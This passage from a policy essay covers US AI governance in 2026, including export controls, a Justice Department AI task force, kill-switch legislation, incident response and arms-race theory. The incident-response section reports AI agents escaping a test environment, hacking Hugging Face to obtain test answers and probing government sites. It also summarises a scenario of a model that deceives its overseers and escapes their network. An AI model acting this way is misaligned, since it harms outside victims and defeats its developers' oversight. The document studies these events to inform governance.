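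The remote-access rule that Commerce issued in November will add to the work. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses covered American chips to give Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the same doubt about this rule as there was about the June order, because the export bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act and then issued the rule without it.

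All this may delay dangerous models abroad by making computing power scarcer, but it does not restrict American developers, who can buy as many chips as they can afford.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche, lead it, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. A memorandum of 13 October, which a law firm summarises in National Law Review, gives the task force six functions:

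- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep its offices from getting in the way of one another's cases;
- recommend enforcement priorities that protect the public and prevent misuse;
- act as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and, where appropriate, other departments;
- take in the work of an AI task force from January 2026 and coordinate civil suits that the department brings;
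- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

The memorandum is about misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Blanche promised to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". A developer that broke the law could count as a bad actor. But prosecutors could not charge a developer that accidentally trained a dangerous model while obeying every law, and none of the six functions involves checking how developers test or contain their models.

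The task force could still help with misuse. If someone used a model to attack hospitals in several states, a single office could stop prosecutors from duplicating work or exposing each other's informants. The task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle in an AI case. The law firm expects this to slow some investigations and give defence lawyers another set of officials to approach. These effects would matter most if the suspect were a large AI company with political connections in Washington.

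### The case for a statute

A defender of the June order would say that a poor legal tool is better than none. Officials believed that people could use Fable 5 to attack computers, and they restricted it within days. If they had been right, waiting for Congress could have done far more harm than 18 days of lost service. Anthropic objects to the method, but it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

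The threat of another letter also gives officials influence over companies that never receive one. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409. At the government's request, another developer had by then limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners, according to Mayer Brown.

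That influence also makes the power easy to abuse. Without published criteria, a company can't tell whether officials are responding to its model or to its politics. When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War in court, and Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but if they did, a company in that position would have little chance of showing it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a post that Paubox quotes.

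Ferren, a former Defense Department official, reports in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned other G7 leaders about relying on American models. Ferren also worries about the defenders who were using such models to repair software before China had anything comparable. An ally whose hospitals depend on a model that Washington can suddenly switch off has good reason to look for another supplier, and the alternative may be a Chinese model with weaker safeguards.

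For loss of control, the larger problem is that export law restricts exports rather than dangerous development itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that a government willing to block models with hacking abilities might also forbid other hazardous work, such as fully automating AI development. But a company could do that work inside one American building without exporting anything. An export order could keep foreign employees away from the project, but Rozenshtein points out that these may include researchers needed to fix the problem.

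A statute could let the government act whenever an AI system is dangerous. In July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to CyberScoop, it would let CISA order frontier AI companies to install ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. This would cover a domestic accident, whoever was using the system. It would not help once someone had copied the model's weights to other computers, and CISA, already short of staff, may find it hard to judge whether a company's switch works.

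A broader law could also cover decisions made before a model's release. American officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but they had no established procedure for deciding whether to let it go ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the government be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Congress could add an emergency power to suspend a model immediately, with the order expiring after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. This would be almost as fast as the June letter, and the company would get a hearing.

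Legislators may write poor criteria, or criteria that new models soon make obsolete, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Trump may also veto anything that looks like licensing. Commerce could make its decisions less arbitrary without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, using a category that export law already reserves for new technologies. Companies would then know before a launch what might lead Commerce to send them a letter, although the rule would still apply only to foreign access.

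## Emergency response to AI incidents

Officials can use an emergency power only if they learn of the emergency in time. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI apparently took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. In September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that agents had also been probing US government websites. The known damage was small, but the cases are rare evidence of how quickly companies and agencies would react to a loss of control.

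### Six steps

A response to an AI incident has six steps, which often overlap. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July intrusion before it knew where the agents came from.

| Step | Who could do it | What they would need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer and the victim; CISA on civilian federal networks, the NSA on military ones | Records of what a developer's agents are doing, and examples of how such agents behave on a network |
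| Notice to government | The developer or the victim, to the FBI or CISA | An agreed contact, a deadline and a definition of an incident |
| Assessment | CAISI and the NSA, with the Energy Department's laboratories for biological or nuclear dangers | Experience of testing the model, and a quick way to reach its developers |
| Containment | The developer, and any cloud company whose computers the system is using | A tested way to stop every copy, and clear legal authority |
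| Attribution | The FBI, with the NSA if the trail leads abroad | Access to developers' records, to compare with the victim's |
| Recovery | The victims, with help from CISA | Clean backups, and a list of everyone affected |

An AI incident is harder to assess than an ordinary computer break-in. Responders have to find out whether the system is still running, whether it has copied itself and whether a person is directing it. The developer can answer these questions fastest, and can also shut the system down if it is running on the developer's own computers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant to preserve that ability. If the system has spread, officials would need to know which cloud companies to call and what they could legally ask those companies to do.

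### Two plans for an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government would detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies. In one, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In another, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The most detailed scenario is a loss of control inside an AI company.

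In that scenario, a new model speeds up the company's research tenfold. Tests suggest that it is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to escape their network. The company still lets it automate much of the research, fearing a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to tell. Officials have heard of the danger but are more concerned about misuse and competition with China.

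The paper does not claim that this is likely. The scenario depends on several assumptions, including that AI will greatly accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control their systems' goals. Wasil and his co-authors argue that a plausible threat deserves a plan. A sceptic could reply that there are too many plausible threats for the government to rehearse for each one. But most of the paper's proposals would be useful in more than one of its scenarios, so their usefulness doesn't depend on predicting the right one.

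Wasil and colleagues identified mostly basic gaps. Officials had no regular way to hear from people inside AI companies, too few of them understood the threats, and it was unclear which department would do what. The National Preparedness Report, a federal assessment of readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks. The researchers proposed regular interviews with company employees, a hotline answered by trained staff, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also proposed an emergency unit with written plans, agreed triggers for using them, and regular drills.

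CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) made a similar case to an administration that disliked regulation. It argued that an AI disaster could hold back American AI for years, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had held back nuclear power. To avoid this, the government should be able to spot new risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents. The paper recommended that AI companies help update CISA's incident response playbooks, that officials and companies hold joint exercises, and that someone review each incident afterwards. It proposed that CAISI lead the government's work on AI risk. It favored starting with voluntary reporting but having a plan ready for mandatory rules.

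By December 2026 the government had adopted some of these ideas, usually in a weaker form:

| Proposal | What has happened |
|---|---|
| An emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force brings departments together, but its main announced task is to write a report |
| Auditors inside companies | Companies that signed the White House accord promised external auditors, who will work for the companies |
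| Protection for model weights | NSPM-11 ordered voluntary partnerships |
| More experts in government | NSPM-11 ordered a reserve of outside experts |
| Communication with rival governments | The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November had not said who would staff it |
| CAISI as the lead agency | Trump gave the NSA the leading role in classified cyber tests |
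| Mandatory incident reporting | Members of Congress have proposed it |

There is little public sign of the hotline or the drills. CAISI also remained small. In July, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) put CAISI's annual funding at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Who knew what, and when

The main events of 2026 were these:

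- May: The behaviour that led to the breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.
- June: An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics.
- About 9 July: The agents first tried to leave their test environment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*.
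- 11 to 13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after this announcement. By the time it contacted Hugging Face, the victim had already gone to the FBI.
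- 21 July: OpenAI publicly took responsibility.
- August: OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.
- 25 September: OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity involving the Securities and Exchange Commission's websites and Census Bureau data. Transluce, an independent research lab, reported a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site.

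OpenAI disputes part of this account. OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that its own security team discovered the activity, and it told Reuters that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies, without specifying them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating exposed credentials when it contacted Hugging Face, and only then connected its test to the breach. This may explain the difference between the accounts, since OpenAI could have found suspicious activity on its own network without knowing where the agents had gone. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

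Little is public about what the agencies did. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to the FBI when OpenAI got in touch, and the FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). CISA, the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director did not immediately answer reporters, according to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (The Korea Times, 2026). Any of these agencies may have helped in private. OpenAI's statement names the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers but does not mention reporting the breach to a government agency.

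Public information about the government websites has similar gaps. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that OpenAI said it had notified the agencies, but gives no date. An Education Department spokesperson said that its reviews had found no evidence of any impact, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). That does not show whether the department noticed the attempt when it happened. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at five state governments, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

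Agents had also drawn data from an FBI crime-statistics site, using access keys that people had left exposed online. An outside researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, discovered this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026). The statistics were meant for the public, so the bureau lost no secrets. But there is no public evidence that a federal agency was the first to notice any of these cases.

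### Whether the agencies were needed

Hugging Face and OpenAI seem to have ended the July incident without much government help. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that Hugging Face found more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent over several days and used an open AI model in its defence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved.

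However, the circumstances were favourable. The victim was a technology company with skilled staff, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI cooperated once it knew what had happened. A small water utility would have had far more trouble defending itself. The agencies would also have more to do if agents attacked many organisations at once, or if their developer was unknown, abroad or unwilling to stop them.

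Federal networks may be among the next systems breached. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security specialists cited old systems, weak separation between networks and reliance on contractors as weaknesses. One company executive guessed that the odds of a comparable federal incident were "seven out of 10". Most of those interviewed thought existing federal security playbooks would still work, because agents use familiar methods, though they move faster.

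If they are right, the government mainly needs a stronger CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that former officials and industry leaders feared the agency could no longer help banks and utilities prepare for AI attacks.

The pre-release tests under Executive Order 14409 would probably not have prevented the breach, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In July, CNAS wanted the White House to extend the order to powerful models that companies use internally. It said these models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

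### Whether voluntary notice was enough

A strict deadline for reporting incidents to the government would have made no difference during the days when OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Developers would also need to monitor their agents well enough to notice when something goes wrong, so CNAS wants companies to report on their monitoring and security practices as well as on incidents.

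The Australian case is better evidence against relying on voluntary notice. OpenAI knew in August about the intrusion into a government health website, but didn't tell the government until at least ten days into September. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that disclosure was slower than the company would have liked, and said it was trying to balance openness with "gaining a clear understanding". That concern is reasonable, since an early report may be wrong, but with earlier notice the government could have started checking its systems while OpenAI was still investigating.

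Companies may never disclose some incidents. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those confined to their own systems. Yet officials may learn more about loss of control from an agent that tries and fails to escape than from one that copies a public database.

Existing federal breach rules mostly require the breached organisation to report. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but these reports do not automatically go to the FBI or CISA. On 25 June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face breach, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to disclose significant AI risks and incidents.

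A broad duty to report incidents could leave officials with too many trivial reports. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes notices about incidents ranging from bypassed access controls to agents posting on public wikis. Companies might also look less hard for incidents if reporting them could lead to prosecution, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds that lawmakers and experts are already debating how to hold companies liable. Requiring a short alert within a day, and only when an agent has entered someone else's system or escaped its developer's control, would avoid much of both problems. The full report could follow weeks later, and Congress could bar prosecutors from using the first alert against the company that sent it.

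The Super Intelligence Force could propose something similar after it reviews the channels for reporting AI incidents, though its charter directs it to work within existing authorities. The government could require incident reports in its contracts with AI companies or ask for them under the White House accord. It could also try using the Defense Production Act's survey power, though a company might challenge this in court. A general duty to report incidents, with penalties, would probably need a new law.

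### Mistaking an American system for a foreign attacker

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that people who hear of a cyberattack suspect a foreign state or a gang of hackers, not a well-known American company. Security agencies have even more reason to think this way, because they spend their time on foreign spies and criminals. An unusually skilled attack on an American AI company looks like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

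In July, Hugging Face avoided this mistake. It recognised that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack and suspected that the agent came from a frontier laboratory, but it did not know which one until OpenAI got in touch. Schneier (2026) points out in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same events would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. A crisis could also follow if the FBI mistook an American model for a Chinese one, and the US and Chinese governments have not explained how their new incident channel would handle such a case.

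Even if the agencies identified the right company, they could misunderstand what went wrong. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the models had turned to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Investigators who saw only a security problem would fix the software flaws but might stop there, and the developer could then train another model with the same tendency. NSPM-11 makes this mistake more likely because its definition of AI incident response does not explicitly cover misaligned models.

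The FBI is better placed than the NSA to avoid both errors, because it can investigate inside the United States while the NSA concentrates on foreign targets. It would need CAISI's help to understand the model's behaviour, and a contact at every frontier developer who could check within hours whether the company's own agents were responsible. Officials could call these contacts before blaming a foreign government.

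## Whether a national security frame speeds up an arms race

Critics of the agencies fear that the habit of suspecting foreign attackers could also distort national AI policy. If intelligence and defence officials take the lead on AI risk, they may come to see China getting powerful AI first as the main danger, and pay less attention to what the AI itself might do. The US would then speed up AI development because it thought China was doing so, China would speed up in response, and developers in both countries would have less time to make their systems safe.

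The risk of speeding up an arms race counts against engagement only if the way officials describe AI changes what governments do and adds to the existing competition between companies for customers and investors.

### How a danger becomes a security issue

In 2001, road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans and terrorists killed about 3,000. Within seven weeks of the September attacks, Congress gave the government broad new surveillance powers, while road deaths remained a matter for ordinary traffic law. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an explanation for such differences in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that a danger becomes a security issue when a speaker with enough authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts that this justifies measures normal politics would rule out.

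They called this process securitisation. The speaker may well be right about the danger. The theory concerns what happens to decisions once the audience agrees: they take priority over other business, and fewer people have a say in them. Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritisation for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger than one state, such as humanity. People can describe advanced AI in either way:

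| Element | AI as a danger to the nation | AI as a danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Officials, company executives | Scientists, some company executives |
| Threat | A rival state that gets powerful AI first | The AI system itself |
| Thing to be protected | The United States, or the democracies | Everyone |
| Audience | The president, Congress, voters | The governments of the leading powers |
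| Exceptional measures | A crash programme, secrecy, emergency spending | A moratorium, inspections, limits on what states may build |

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten issues that people had presented as threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. He found that governments took effective action when the great powers agreed that humanity was in danger and put that danger first, but failed to do so when leaders worried more about losing ground to a rival.

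His clearest example of failure is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Leaders on both sides saw that an arms race would endanger everyone, but decided that going without the bomb was worse. His examples of partial success include the ozone treaty, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on biological weapons.

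The causation in the pattern Sears found may run the other way, since governments may find it easier to talk about humanity when restraint requires them to give up little. For example, chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after a review that his defence secretary had requested. One argument for doing so was that a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from cheap weapons that poorer states could copy. Security officials thinking about national security therefore helped bring about restraint, although the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and secretly broke it. AI looks more like atomic energy than like the ozone layer, since both governments expect military benefits from it. Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to produce an agreement, though the wrong wording could still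 prevent one.

### The argument for an American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the national security frame in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make many years of progress in about one. This would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He argued that a state with superintelligence could overpower any rival, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons. He also thought private companies could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, so he both expected and wanted the US government to take charge of building it.

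Critics most need to answer Aschenbrenner's argument about safety. He argues that developers are most likely to lose control while AI is rapidly improving AI, because their methods of control may stop working faster than they can replace them. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months at that point to fix the problem, but a country two months ahead could not. He therefore wants the leader to have a long enough lead to give up part of it for caution. He also thought that Washington could use a commanding lead to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for restraint. On this view, opposing a national effort will lead to the close race that its opponents fear, because careless companies will let China catch up.

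### Why racing might defeat itself

Critics who draw on Sears doubt that a project would ever use its lead to slow down, because staff who believe that national survival depends on being ahead will always find a reason to go on. A crash programme would also bring forward the day when someone has to control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner dismissed the main alternative, a pause, as "clearly not the way" without comparing it with his own plan. The critics add that a deal may be easier to reach before anyone has superintelligence than it was in 1946, when the United States already had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union would not promise to go without it.

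Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take a different approach. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, then ask what follows. If China's leaders believed it, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might try to steal the model or attack the data centres and chip factories behind it, perhaps in a limited way that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

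- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. The project would need so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers that this is unlikely.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the spare time that was supposed to pay for safety doesn't exist.

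The assumptions also make loss of control worse. A system that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous system to lose control of. It would also have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of its rivals, which would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it.

Many people describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They use made-up payoffs to illustrate the idea. These are the payoffs to one of the two governments:

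| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a government does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If that value were 9, the government would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were above 10, the government would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma again.

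Most of the dispute with Aschenbrenner is over that number. People who think American engineers could probably control a superintelligence will put it high, while those who expect war, or a system that nobody can control, will put it low. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might race even while fearing disaster. In their example, American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, the leaders will build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

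The prediction of war is the weaker part of the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but give several reasons why China or the United States might not attack. Each has nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not stop the other's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war over computers that have so far done no harm. They still think a government might run the risk if it could see the other side's AI improving itself rapidly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

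They also point out that many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes them careless about loss of control, but also less likely to start a war to prevent it. Persuading security officials to take advanced AI more seriously could therefore backfire. If they came to believe that superintelligence was near and would decide the balance of power, but still thought it would be easy to control, they would have a new reason to race or attack and no new reason to be cautious.

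### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled some of these pressures mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

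A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each can see the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s* and wins, the follower can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The follower could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its payoff would then be almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore raises its safety level to that point and no further:

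*s* = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Both sides can find support here. A longer lead allows more caution, as Aschenbrenner says, which is a reason to protect an existing lead from theft, while more enmity reduces caution. The two effects can cancel out. If a policy doubles both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

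Information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, which is a problem for intelligence agencies because they gather it. In a race between two teams with complete enmity, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level averages only about 0.33, because the leader can tell when the race is close and reduces safety to stay ahead.

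The numbers are not forecasts, and the result depends on several assumptions: there is a single prize, each team chooses its safety level once, and teams cannot negotiate, inspect each other's work or sabotage it. If teams could make agreements, information might reduce the danger, because each side could check that the other was keeping its word.

Two more of the model's assumptions matter for Aschenbrenner's plan. The first is that the lead comes from luck, so gaining it doesn't provoke a rival. A government that creates a lead through a crash programme may prompt its rival to start one too. The second is that the leader understands the danger and would choose safety if its lead allowed. Leaders who think loss of control is a fantasy have no reason to use a longer lead to make AI safer.

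### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice raced hard against an opponent that was much further behind than Americans feared. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. They warned that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was working on uranium. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and the German army had started a research programme.

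Early in 1942 German army officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they gave up control of the research. The Americans did not know this, and that year they turned their work into a large military programme, the Manhattan Project. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, and the United States used two against Japan in August. The Soviet Union, whose spies had followed the work, then hurried to complete its own bomb.

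Critics of the national frame have good reason to cite this case. Outside experts warned the government about a rival, the government built an institution to beat it, and the institution kept going after its original reason had disappeared. It also helped start a real race with a different country. However, the United States was still at war with Japan, which gave its leaders another reason to finish. And if Germany had been close to building a bomb, starting late could have been a catastrophe.

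The project's scientists took at least one extreme risk seriously. When some of them wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, others did the calculations before the test and found that it would not. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The calculation needed only a few physicists and did not delay the bomb. Working out how to control an advanced AI could take much longer, and the leaders of a rushed programme may be less willing to wait.

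Fear of a missile gap began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed as a long-range missile. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 such missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these overestimates by boasting. John F. Kennedy then made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign.

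The agencies also found the error. American satellites began sending back photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and in September 1961 analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was even lower. Kennedy expanded the American missile force anyway, and it eventually included about a thousand land-based Minuteman missiles. When his administration made America's superiority public, the Soviet position looked weak, and many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

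In the race model's terms, American leaders had underestimated their lead. A leader with a true lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.4, but if it thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.2. Good intelligence corrects this mistake, an advantage the model leaves out because it assumes teams are never misinformed. But the photographs arrived after politicians had made promises and companies had won contracts, and they did not stop the build-up.

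### Restraint from the same agencies

Security agencies have also helped to restrain arms races and reduce their dangers. The satellites that disproved the missile gap later helped the superpowers check each other's compliance with arms control treaties. From the early 1990s the Defense Department paid to dismantle Soviet missiles and secure nuclear material in the former Soviet republics, because it believed Russian weakness could endanger Americans. Katzke and Futerman point to a 1990 statement in which Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce the incentives for a nuclear first strike, partly by favouring weapons that could survive one. In effect, each side accepted that it was safer if the other did not fear a surprise attack.

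Officials can reason in the same way about AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two AI executives argued on security grounds against racing for superintelligence. They thought an American attempt at a monopoly could provoke a pre-emptive strike. They expected rival governments to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such project. Experts at RAND considered that expectation optimistic, because cloud computing can spread the work over many sites and governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had got.

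Still, most of this restraint came late, after American and Soviet leaders had survived long enough to learn that they needed to cooperate. If a loss of control over AI were irreversible, governments would have no such chance to learn.

### Who promotes the race

Some of the people who present AI as a national security issue have other things to gain from doing so. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that AI companies had shifted from talking about benefits for humanity to competition with China. She thought that executives such as Sam Altman sincerely believed that the winner would take all. But the message also brought them support for infrastructure and helped them influence regulation, and she considered rivalry with China almost the only argument that could still win support from both American parties. According to Semafor, OpenAI told the Trump administration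 in 2025 that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones could not train on copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Werner worried that Chinese leaders could hear all this too. If they believed that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, they might invest far more in AI, steal American models or try to disrupt the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. She described a loop in which each government takes the other's reaction as proof that it was right.

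Werner's evidence is mostly about chips. After the United States restricted chip sales, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make semiconductors, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. The export limits look like retaliation. The fund was China's third in a decade, so China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the American restrictions of 2022. American policy probably added to that effort. She herself did not want China to achieve parity.

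Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, written in early 2025, extended the criticism to people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. Leicht argued that many people were making a takeover of AI by the security establishment more likely by predicting it as though it were certain. Large developers could use security requirements to keep out smaller competitors, and defence firms could win contracts. Safety advocates had found that Republicans who disliked regulating AI as a commercial product might agree to make it more reliable as a strategic one. Other organisations saw where the debate was heading and presented their own proposals in security terms so as not to be left out.

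Leicht thought the advocates might regret this. Secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to disagree, and officials would be unlikely to give up a role once they had it. Military competition could encourage developers to cut more corners than commercial competition did. As evidence that the process had hardly begun, he noted that defence contracts for AI were small and that Trump had presented a $500 billion investment in computing as a civilian achievement. That evidence is now out of date, since by June 2026 Trump had given the NSA the final say over which models exceed the government's cyber threshold.

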